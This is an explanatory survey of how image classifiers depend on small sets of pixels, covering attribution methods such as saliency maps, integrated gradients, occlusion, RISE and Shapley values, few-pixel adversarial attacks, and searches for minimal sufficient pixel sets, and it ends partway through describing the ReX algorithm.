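# Finding small sets of pixels that drive an image classifier's output, and their use in attribution and attacks

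## What does it mean for a few pixels to drive a classifier's output?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck", "frog" or "the digit 3". Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers in the network, called weights, until the network's labels agree with the labels people have given to many example images. The trained network can then label any image of the right size, but the label alone doesn't show which parts of the image it depended on.

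An image classifier may keep the same label when nearly the whole image is blacked out, yet change it when a single pixel is recoloured. Attribution research tries to explain a prediction by finding the pixels responsible for it, usually by giving each pixel a score for its contribution. Research on few-pixel attacks looks for pixels that change the prediction when an attacker alters only those pixels. Whether both are looking for the same pixels depends on what "driving" the output means, and the term has at least three reasonable meanings.

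### Images, logits and margins

A pixel is one point in the grid that makes up a digital image. A grey image stores one number per pixel, its brightness. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, one for each of its red, green and blue channels. Image files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. In a grey image, 0 is black and 1 is white. The input to the network is a list of these numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image h pixels high and w wide as a list of hw numbers, and a colour image of the same size as a list of 3hw.

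Three public collections of labelled images supply most of the experiments on few-pixel changes.

| Dataset | Content | Labels | Usual size | Pixels | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 10 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs of many kinds of object and animal | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 150,528 |

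ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and researchers crop or rescale them before use, most often to 224 × 224. At that size, one pixel is about 0.002% of the image, compared with about 0.1% for a CIFAR-10 image. Image size therefore matters when comparing results, since changing 50 pixels of an ImageNet photograph alters roughly the same share of the picture as changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image.

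Inside the network, the numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 without changing their order, so the label stays the same.

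How safe a label is depends on the gap between the top logit and the next one. This gap is the margin. For an image x with class y, and writing f for the logits,

m(x) = f_y(x) − the largest f_j(x) among the other classes j.

Here y may be the predicted class or the true class, which are the same for a correctly classified image. Suppose "frog" has a logit of 7.1, "cat" has 5.9, and every other class has less. The margin is 1.2, and the predicted label changes once the margin falls below zero. An attacker can cause this by lowering the "frog" logit, raising the "cat" logit, or both, so the margin is a better guide to label changes than the "frog" logit alone.

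The gradient of the margin (or of a single logit) is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is the rate at which the output rises as that number increases with the others fixed. A positive slope means that brightening the pixel raises the output, a negative slope means that it lowers the output, and a larger slope in either direction means a stronger effect. Software can compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, using the same method that is used to adjust the weights in training.

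The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, though, and turning a black pixel white is not a small change. In a ReLU network, each logit is an exact linear formula in the pixel values as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) builds on this fact. The gradient is right about changes of any size that don't cause a unit to switch. Once a unit switches, a different formula applies and the old gradient may mislead.

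Computing a gradient directly requires access to the weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, while one who can only submit images and read the outputs has black-box access. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks more broadly, as attacks made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study them. Black-box attacks differ in how much of the output they need. The attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) needs the network's class probabilities. The simplest attack in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) needs only the predicted label, because it alters pixels at random and checks whether the network makes an error.

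### Counting changed pixels

There are several ways to measure the size of a change to an image. Few-pixel research counts the pixels that differ between the original image and the changed one, regardless of how much they differ. Mathematicians call this count the L0 "norm", although it is not a true norm, because doubling a change should double its norm but leaves the number of changed pixels the same. A k-pixel attack has a pixel budget of k, meaning that it may change at most k pixels, each to any colour the image format allows. On a scale from 0 to 1, a channel with value x can therefore decrease by at most x or increase by at most 1 − x.

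Each pixel in a colour image has three channel values, so turning a grey pixel bright red can count as one change or three. Carlini and Wagner count one changed pixel if any of its three channels differs. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) argue for the same rule in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. They reason that an image is a two-dimensional array of pixels, so the pixel is the natural unit. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead let their attack alter each channel value independently, which means it can change 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image of 1,024 pixels. The number of changed values does not determine the number of changed pixels, since 24 changed values may lie in as few as 8 pixels or as many as 24. From here on, k counts pixels unless stated otherwise.

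In much of the wider literature on adversarial examples (images deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels them), the attacker can instead change every pixel, but only by a limited amount. The usual measure of that amount is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. Such changes can be invisible. For example, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a step of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. A few-pixel attack leaves nearly all of the image unchanged, but the altered pixels are often easy to see, like a bright dot on a dark coat.

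Su and colleagues describe the difference between few-pixel attacks and attacks with an L∞ limit geometrically. They treat each pixel as one axis of a space, so an image is a point in that space. For an image of three grey pixels, a one-pixel attack searches the three lines that run through the point parallel to the axes, and a two-pixel attack searches the three planes that each contain two of those lines. These attacks can move the point a long way, but only along one or two axes at a time. An attack with an L∞ limit searches a small solid cube around the point.

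### Sensitive, sufficient or able to flip the label

The output's sensitivity to a pixel is how much the margin would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. The gradient measures this directly.

We can also call a set of pixels sufficient if the classifier still returns the original label when all the other pixels are replaced with a baseline, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) also requires the set to be minimal, meaning that dropping any pixel from it would lose the label. An image can have several minimal sets of quite different sizes, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest.

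A few pixels can also drive the output in the sense that changing them, and nothing else, can flip the label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it alone can make the network misclassify the image, and they extend the definition to sets of pixels. In the literature on explanation, a minimal set of this kind is called a contrastive explanation. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) also defines a necessary explanation, which is a minimal set of pixels that changes the label when replaced by the baseline, with the rest of the image intact. This definition is narrower because masking tries only one replacement colour, while an attacker can choose any.

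These questions can have different answers, so a pixel can be important in one sense but not in another. A classifier small enough to check by hand shows this.

### An example with three pixels

Take an image of three grey pixels a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and a classifier with two labels, A and B. It computes the score

s = 2a − 3b + 0.5c − 0.1

and returns A when s is positive and B otherwise, so s serves as the margin of A over B. The image is (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 1): white, black, white. Its score is 2 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 2.4, and its label is A.

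| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input | s with only this pixel kept, the others at 0 | Lowest s from changing this pixel alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| b | 0 | −3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The gradient consists of the three weights, of which b's is the largest in size, followed by a's and then c's. Multiplying each weight by the pixel's current value gives a different order, with a first, c second, and b last at zero. Both rankings are correct, because the score would respond most strongly to a change in b, but b is black and so contributes nothing to the current score of 2.4. In this linear case, gradient times input also equals the drop in s from blacking out each pixel separately: 2 for a, 0.5 for c, and 0 for b.

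Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as a difference between local attribution, which concerns tiny changes around the image, and global attribution, which concerns a pixel's effect relative to a baseline. Integrated gradients, which is widely used, is a global method. The terminology is not settled. The "saliency map" of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, consists of gradient sizes and would rank b highest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on text models, uses "saliency" only for measures like gradient times input and calls what the plain gradient measures "sensitivity".

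A set of pixels is sufficient if keeping only those pixels, and setting the rest to a baseline value, preserves the label. With black as the baseline, keeping a alone gives s = 1.9 and keeping c alone gives 0.4, so either pixel by itself preserves label A. Keeping b alone gives −0.1, which is label B. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {a} and {c}, and b, the pixel with the largest gradient, is in neither. These sets depend on the baseline, even for the same classifier and image. With white as the baseline, keeping a, c, or both gives (1, 1, 1) and a score of −0.6, which is label B, while keeping b alone gives back the original image. The only minimal sufficient set is then {b}.

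Grouping pixels by whether changing them flips the label gives yet another result. Raising b above 0.8 makes s negative, so b is a critical pixel. It is the only one, because changing a alone can lower s only to 0.4, and changing c alone only to 1.9. Blacking out both a and c lowers s to −0.1, so the contrastive explanations are {b} and {a, c}. A test that only blacks pixels out would find {a, c} but miss {b}, because b is already black. Although a alone is enough to keep label A against a black background, an attacker can still flip the label by turning b white while a stays at 1. Keeping the label whatever values the other pixels take is a much stricter requirement.

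In the same image, darkening a and c and brightening b, all by the same amount, lowers s by 5.5 times that amount. Changing every pixel by 0.44 therefore flips the label, whereas flipping it through b alone takes a change of a little over 0.8. Spreading the change over three pixels makes each change only modestly smaller, but spreading it over 150,528 values can make each one far smaller, because many tiny effects add up.

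In this example the critical pixel has the largest gradient, but this is partly luck. If the weight of b were +3, its gradient would be just as large, but no permitted change to b could weaken label A, because b is already 0 and raising it would only raise s. An attacker therefore has to consider the gradient's sign and how far the pixel's value can change, as well as the gradient's size.

Researchers have used the gradient for both attribution and attacks. Simonyan and colleagues introduced their map to show which parts of a picture matter for a class, and noted that the pixels with large gradients are those that need the least change to affect the score the most. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted the idea into "adversarial saliency maps" for choosing which inputs to alter. By 2018, Gopinath and colleagues were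 using a single ranking of important pixels both to explain a prediction and to narrow the search for one- and two-pixel attacks.

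## How do attribution methods rank pixels?

An attribution method scores each pixel's importance to one prediction, and sorting the scores ranks the pixels. The main methods date from 2013 to 2018. Some use the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, while others cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. In the formulas here, f(x) is the output to explain (a logit, a probability or a margin), x is the image, x_i is the value of pixel i, and x′ is the baseline.

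### Scores from a single gradient

The saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013 uses the size of the gradient:

score_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

One method ranks pixels by the size of the gradient, extending an idea from linear classifiers, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of those weights. A colour pixel has three channel values, and the method uses the largest.

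Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so, as Ancona and colleagues point out, the map cannot separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. A more serious problem is that the output may have levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the network's only input gets a score of zero, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

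Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, got clearer maps by multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value:

score_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

Gradient times input is a first-order estimate of how much f would drop if pixel i went to zero. Unlike the saliency map, it keeps the sign, but it fails when the output is flat. In one example, two inputs of −1 lower the output from 0.5 to 0.1, yet both gradients are zero because the ReLU in between is inactive. It also gives zero to every black pixel, such as b in the three-pixel example.

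### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

The remedy of Sundararajan and colleagues is to average the gradient over a whole series of images, from the baseline to the actual picture. Integrated gradients moves every pixel in a straight line from its baseline value to its real value, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change:

score_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

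In the one-ReLU network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

That match illustrates completeness, the general property that the scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). It holds because the change in f at each small step along the path is the sum of the pixels' slopes times their movements, and these changes add up to the total change. Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off.

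Completeness does not determine which baseline to use. In the three-pixel example, where s = 2a − 3b + 0.5c − 0.1 and the image is white, black, white, the gradient is the same at every input, so each pixel's score is its weight times (pixel value − baseline value).

| Baseline | s at the baseline | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
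| Mid-grey | −0.35 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| White | −0.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Pixel b is the only one that can flip the label by itself. With a black baseline it scores 0 and ranks last, but with a white baseline it scores 3 and the other two pixels score 0. Every row satisfies completeness exactly, but the scores in each row account for a different comparison, which is why the classifier's output is higher for this image than for a black, grey or white one.

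Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or random noise. Here black has the score closest to zero, so following this advice would mean choosing the baseline that hides b. The same thing happens in photographs, because any pixel that equals the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero. For example, the blackest parts of a black dog cannot rank high against a black baseline.

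The straight path from x′ to x is also a choice. Other paths satisfy completeness, but only the straight one always gives equal scores to two pixels that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that still satisfies completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of these scores, reports that the original form of integrated gradients is still the most widely used path method.

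### Covering pixels

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". Shrinking the square to one pixel gives the score

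score_i = f(x) − f(x with pixel i set to the baseline)

Occlusion measures the exact change in the output, but only for one replacement colour. It is also slow because it needs one run of the network per pixel, or 50,176 runs for a 224 × 224 image. The map also depends on the size of the square. When Ancona and colleagues varied it, the map centred on the main subject only with the larger squares.

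Occluding one pixel at a time misses redundant evidence. Suppose the output is the larger of two pixel values and both pixels are white. Blacking out either one changes nothing, so both score zero, although blacking out both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Ancona and colleagues saw a similar effect in an MNIST image of the digit zero. Blacking out pixels in the order given by one-pixel occlusion lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order given by integrated gradients had the greater effect. They suggest that many pixels in the middle of the digit have a large effect only when removed together.

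Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered many regions at once, at random. RISE multiplies the image by a random mask M, which keeps some regions and darkens others, and records the class probability. A pixel's score is the average probability over the masks that keep it:

score_i ≈ (1 / (E[M] × N)) × Σ f(x ⊙ M_n) × M_n(i), summed over N masks

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average mask value. Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid of cells, kept or dropped with equal probability. RISE then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it at random. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another.

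RISE uses a coarse grid because masking every pixel independently would need far more samples, and because scattered single-pixel changes might disturb the classifier, as an attack does. But each cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels, so RISE finds regions rather than single decisive pixels. A pixel that makes no difference scores the average probability over all masks, not zero, so only the order of the scores is meaningful.

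### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For an image, start from the baseline and put the real pixels back one at a time in some order. Each pixel gets credit for the change in f when it arrives. The Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With n pixels, and f(S) for the output when only the pixels in the set S are present,

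score_i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

In the example of two redundant white pixels, whichever pixel is added first gets all the credit. Each comes first in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of ½, while occlusion scores both zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

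The exact calculation is infeasible for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so there are 2^784 possible sets. Sampling a few orders is possible, but each order takes another 50,176 runs of the network for a 224 × 224 image. Kernel SHAP, one of the approximations in Lundberg and Lee's SHAP family, fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of masked inputs. A common shortcut for photographs is to group neighbouring pixels into patches and rank the patches instead.

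Even exact Shapley values are not the only reasonable attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them with integrated gradients on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because the smaller value alone limits the output. Shapley values give ½ to each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and they call the preference for one over the other somewhat subjective. On a linear function the two methods agree if they use the same baseline, so Shapley values would match every row of the table for the three-pixel image.

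### Testing a ranking by deleting pixels

Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so researchers test rankings indirectly. The most common tests are the deletion and insertion curves of Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion test sets pixels to zero in batches, most important first, and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. With the ResNet50 network on ImageNet, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the gradients at a late layer of the network, had 0.123 and 0.677.

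*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compares attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, three convolutional and one a vision transformer. Its main measure is the insertion area minus the deletion area. The paper also tests its own method, Ra-NEM, which trains a second network on 10,000 images to output a ranking directly. The table shows five of the nine methods. Grad-SHAP is a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. The third column gives results from a test described later.

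| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Rank correlation after randomising the weights | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.294 | 0.075 | 0.008 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.016 | 0.092 |
| RISE | 0.422 | −0.017 | 12.835 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

The older methods are still used, at least as baselines, and the plain saliency map does worst. Ra-NEM's lead is not very surprising, because its training maximises the same curves used to judge it. The order also varies between networks. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, RISE came first and Ra-NEM fifth.

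Møller and colleagues also set pixels to zero in order of importance and measured what share of the image they had to black out before the label changed. On ResNet50, the share was 17% with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24% with RISE's and 31% with the ranking from integrated gradients. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, integrated gradients needed 53%. Even 17% of a 224 × 224 image is more than 8,000 pixels. Blacking out the most important pixels is therefore much less efficient at changing the label than the attacks in later sections, which choose both the pixels and their new colours.

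The deletion test depends on the baseline, just as the scores do. In the three-pixel image, gradient times input ranks the pixels a, c, b, and blacking them out in that order takes s from 2.4 to 0.4, then to −0.1. The saliency map ranks them b, a, c, and blacking out b first leaves s unchanged, so gradient times input does better on the test. If deletion meant painting pixels white, the saliency map would do better, since painting b white takes s from 2.4 to −0.6.

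### Images unlike the training data

The standard objection to these tests is that a photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that the score might drop for that reason alone. They could find no empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the network or in the attribution method, so they turned to formal properties such as completeness. Unfamiliar images can also raise the score. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may classify an oval region pasted on a plain canvas as a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image.

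One reply is to choose a less disruptive replacement for the removed pixels and check that the choice doesn't change the result. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses both ordinary deletion and ROAD, a test that replaces each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its surroundings. Møller and colleagues repeated their ConvNeXt test with noise, zeros and blur. The scores changed considerably (RISE scored 0.266, 0.267 and 0.198), but Ra-NEM always beat RISE, and RISE always beat integrated gradients. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* acknowledges that virtually all its masked images are unlike the training data, but takes the fact that networks still label them sensibly as a sign that the networks can handle them.

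A more thorough solution is to train the network on images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as remove-and-retrain (ROAR). The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures the loss of accuracy, repeating the training five times for each method and each level of removal. If accuracy does not fall, the removed pixels were apparently not needed. Some popular methods do badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a CIFAR-10 experiment in which removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

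That result is hard to interpret. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until the last of them is removed. When a map highlights scattered dots, a new network can also recover the missing pixels from their neighbours, which is harder when a smooth map removes whole regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. Retraining can also introduce clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels are themselves information, so a retrained network could still recognise a cat from a cat-shaped hole. Because ROAR tests a retrained network, it shows which pixels are useful for the task, and these may not be the ones the original network used.

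Insertion and deletion curves have another limitation, which no choice of replacement colour fixes. A network might reach the same answer for a partly masked image through different internal computations, and the curves would not reveal this, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out.

### Randomising the weights

Another test checks whether an explanation of a trained network changes when the network loses what it learned, as it should. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces the weights with random numbers, either all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals backwards through each ReLU, did badly. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), its maps did not depend on the weights, so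 they could not help explain what the network had learned.

Integrated gradients passes the sanity check of randomizing the model's layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation between the method's maps before and after randomization fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. The third column of Møller and colleagues' table shows the same for the other methods, on a subset of 100 images.

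*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the task and the data. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. Passing also doesn't mean a method ranks pixels well, since the saliency map passes but has the lowest insertion-minus-deletion score in the table.

### What a ranking leaves out

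A ranking doesn't show how many of the top pixels are enough to keep the label. Testing whether the first 40 are enough, for example, requires more runs of the network on masked images.

There may be no single correct ranking of pixels. Møller and colleagues note that a single ranking works only if the best set of n pixels always lies inside the best set of n + 1. For example, an image might have three white pixels and a black baseline, with an output equal to the larger of 0.6x₁ and min(x₂, x₃). The best single pixel to keep is x₁, which gives 0.6. The best pair is x₂ and x₃, which gives 1 but leaves out x₁, so no ranking can produce both the best single pixel and the best pair.

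The scores of single pixels also do not generally add up to the effect of removing them as a group. Completeness fixes only the total over all pixels. Ancona and colleagues proved that for the methods they compared, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and one-pixel occlusion, the scores match the effect of removing every possible set only if the network behaves linearly. One score per pixel cannot record how pixels interact. Ancona and colleagues also measured the mismatch on 100 random sets of each size from each image. One-pixel occlusion was exact for single pixels, by definition, but its predictions got steadily worse as the sets grew.

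Finally, the scores don't measure how an arbitrary large change to a pixel would affect the output. A colour pixel with 256 levels per channel can take 16.8 million colours, and a baseline supplies only one of them. Repeating the calculation with other baselines helps only partly, because each baseline produces its own ranking and none shows which colour would change the output most.

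## How few pixels are enough to keep a prediction?

Researchers test how many pixels a classifier needs by searching for a set that keeps the label when the rest of the image is blank. Published results range from 1 or 2% of the image to about 25%, and to more than half if the network must also stay as confident as before. Much of that range comes from differences in the search method and in what counts as keeping the prediction.

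### Minimal sets and smallest sets

A set of pixels is sufficient if the network still predicts the same label when all other pixels are set to the baseline. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. Some researchers also require the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to the label, to reach a threshold τ.

The earlier image of three white pixels, with an output equal to the larger of 0.6x₁ and min(x₂, x₃), has minimal sets of different sizes. Suppose the label stays the same as long as the output is at least 0.5. Against a black baseline, x₁ alone is sufficient, with an output of 0.6. The pair x₂ and x₃ is also sufficient, with an output of 1. Replacing either pixel in the pair with black lowers the output to 0, so the pair is minimal even though it is twice the size of the smallest set.

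Checking that a set is sufficient takes one run of the network, but checking that it is minimal is much harder, because a set of 40 pixels contains more than a trillion smaller sets. Removing one pixel at a time would be enough to check this if restoring more of the original image could never lose the label, but with real classifiers it can. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a classifier labels a small set of pixels from a ladybug photograph "ladybug", the same set with at most 20 more pixels "eft" (a young newt), and the whole photograph "ladybug".

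Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) proved in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that computing these sets exactly is intractable. Deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient one is co-NP-complete. A smaller sufficient set, once found, quickly proves that a candidate is not minimal, but there is no known general way to confirm that no such set exists without a search that can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Practical methods therefore return sets that are certainly sufficient but only approximately minimal, so their sizes are upper limits on the size of the smallest set.

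### Backward selection

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a method called sufficient input subsets, which starts from the full image and masks pixels one at a time. At each step, it tries masking each remaining pixel, then permanently masks the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest. Once every pixel is masked, it restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold τ. The restored pixels are the sufficient set.

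Removal continues to the end because the confidence can fall below the threshold and then recover as more pixels are removed. Stopping the first time it falls below might therefore return a larger set than necessary. Working backwards also helps with pixels that matter only in combination. Adding x₂ or x₃ alone doesn't raise the confidence, so a search that adds one pixel at a time may never try them together.

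After finding a set, the method masks it and searches the rest of the image for another, stopping when the remaining pixels can no longer reach the threshold. In the three-pixel example, the output stays at 1 when x₁ is masked first, so backward selection discards x₁ and returns the other two pixels, then finds x₁ on its second pass.

Carter and colleagues proved that removing any single pixel from a returned set takes the confidence below τ. This is a weaker property than minimality, because removing several pixels at once might still be harmless. Suppose an image has three white pixels p, q and r, and keeps its label while

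s = p − 2|q − r| − 0.5

is positive. With all three pixels, s is 0.5, and with p alone it is also 0.5. But masking only q or only r gives −1.5, and masking only p gives −0.5. Backward selection takes the least harmful first step, which is to mask p, the one pixel that would have been enough. It ends up returning all three.

On MNIST, with τ at 0.7, the sets differed between two networks of similar accuracy. One was convolutional, applying the same small filters all over the image, and the other was fully connected, with every pixel feeding every unit of the first layer. For the digit 4, the convolutional network's sets were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the fully connected network's sets had pixels throughout it. A set that was enough for one network was usually not enough for the other.

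### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks and required 99% confidence. On average, 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels were enough, or 22 to 26 of the 1,024. To a person, these pixels look like meaningless scattered dots. They call this overinterpretation, which means that a network confidently assigns a class based on parts of an image that contain nothing people would recognise.

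Four people tried to label 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40% with 30% of the pixels and to 68% with half of them. People get about 94% on whole images.

Backward selection is too slow for ImageNet because one image of 299 × 299 pixels would take about 4 billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues instead used the gradient to remove 100 pixels at a time. The network, Inception v3, then needed 9.1% of the image on average to reach 90% confidence. The average for a class ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of the remaining pixels were in the background, such as the table around a pizza or the sky behind a traffic light. In a sample of images, the pixels with the largest gradients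 were often among the first removed, so a plain saliency map would have been a poor way to find these sets.

However, the positions of the pixels depend partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version tended to select pixels near the edges of the image, unlike the original version. One network's sets also clustered along the bottom edge, but they moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. The selection of background pixels on ImageNet may therefore result partly from the gradient method as well as from the network.

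Neural networks are often overconfident, so the small sets might have reflected a quirk of the trained networks rather than real information in the pixels. To test this, the researchers kept 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image and 10% in every ImageNet image, set the rest to zero, and trained new networks on these images. They did the same with randomly chosen pixels. Each network in the table was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on.

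| Network | Dataset | Accuracy on full images | On selected pixels | On random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels carry valid statistical signals that generalise to new images. The ImageNet results support this only weakly, because random pixels did nearly as well. A tenth of the pixels, spread evenly, forms a coarse copy of the whole photograph.

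On CIFAR-10 the gap is large, but the selection itself may reveal the original network's prediction. In every image, including the test images, the selected pixels were those that best supported the label the original network predicted, so a new network could learn to recover that label from the selection. In the paper, ResNet20 gets 92.5% on full images but 94.9%, almost exactly ResNet18's accuracy, when it sees only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected. It is hard to explain why removing 95% of each image would make ResNet20 more accurate unless the remaining pixels convey ResNet18's prediction.

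### The ReX algorithm

ReX, a program by Chockler and colleagues, searches by region and needs only the classifier's labels, not its gradients. It relies on each part's causal responsibility, which is one divided by the number of parts in the smallest sufficient combination that includes it. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is sufficient by itself has a responsibility of 1. If the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, each has a responsibility of 1/5.

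The algorithm works as follows.

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Make 14 masked copies, one for each way of leaving one, two or three rectangles visible, and run the classifier on each.
3. Work out each rectangle's responsibility from the copies that kept the label.
4. Split the rectangles with high responsibility into four again, and repeat. If two rectangles keep the label only together, leave one visible while splitting the other, then swap them.
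5. Stop when the rectangles contain fewer than 10 pixels, when they all have the same responsibility, or when no smaller combination keeps the label.
6. Divide each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels. Start again from a new random split, 20 times by default, and average the results.
7. Starting from a blank baseline image, add pixels in order of average responsibility until the original label returns.

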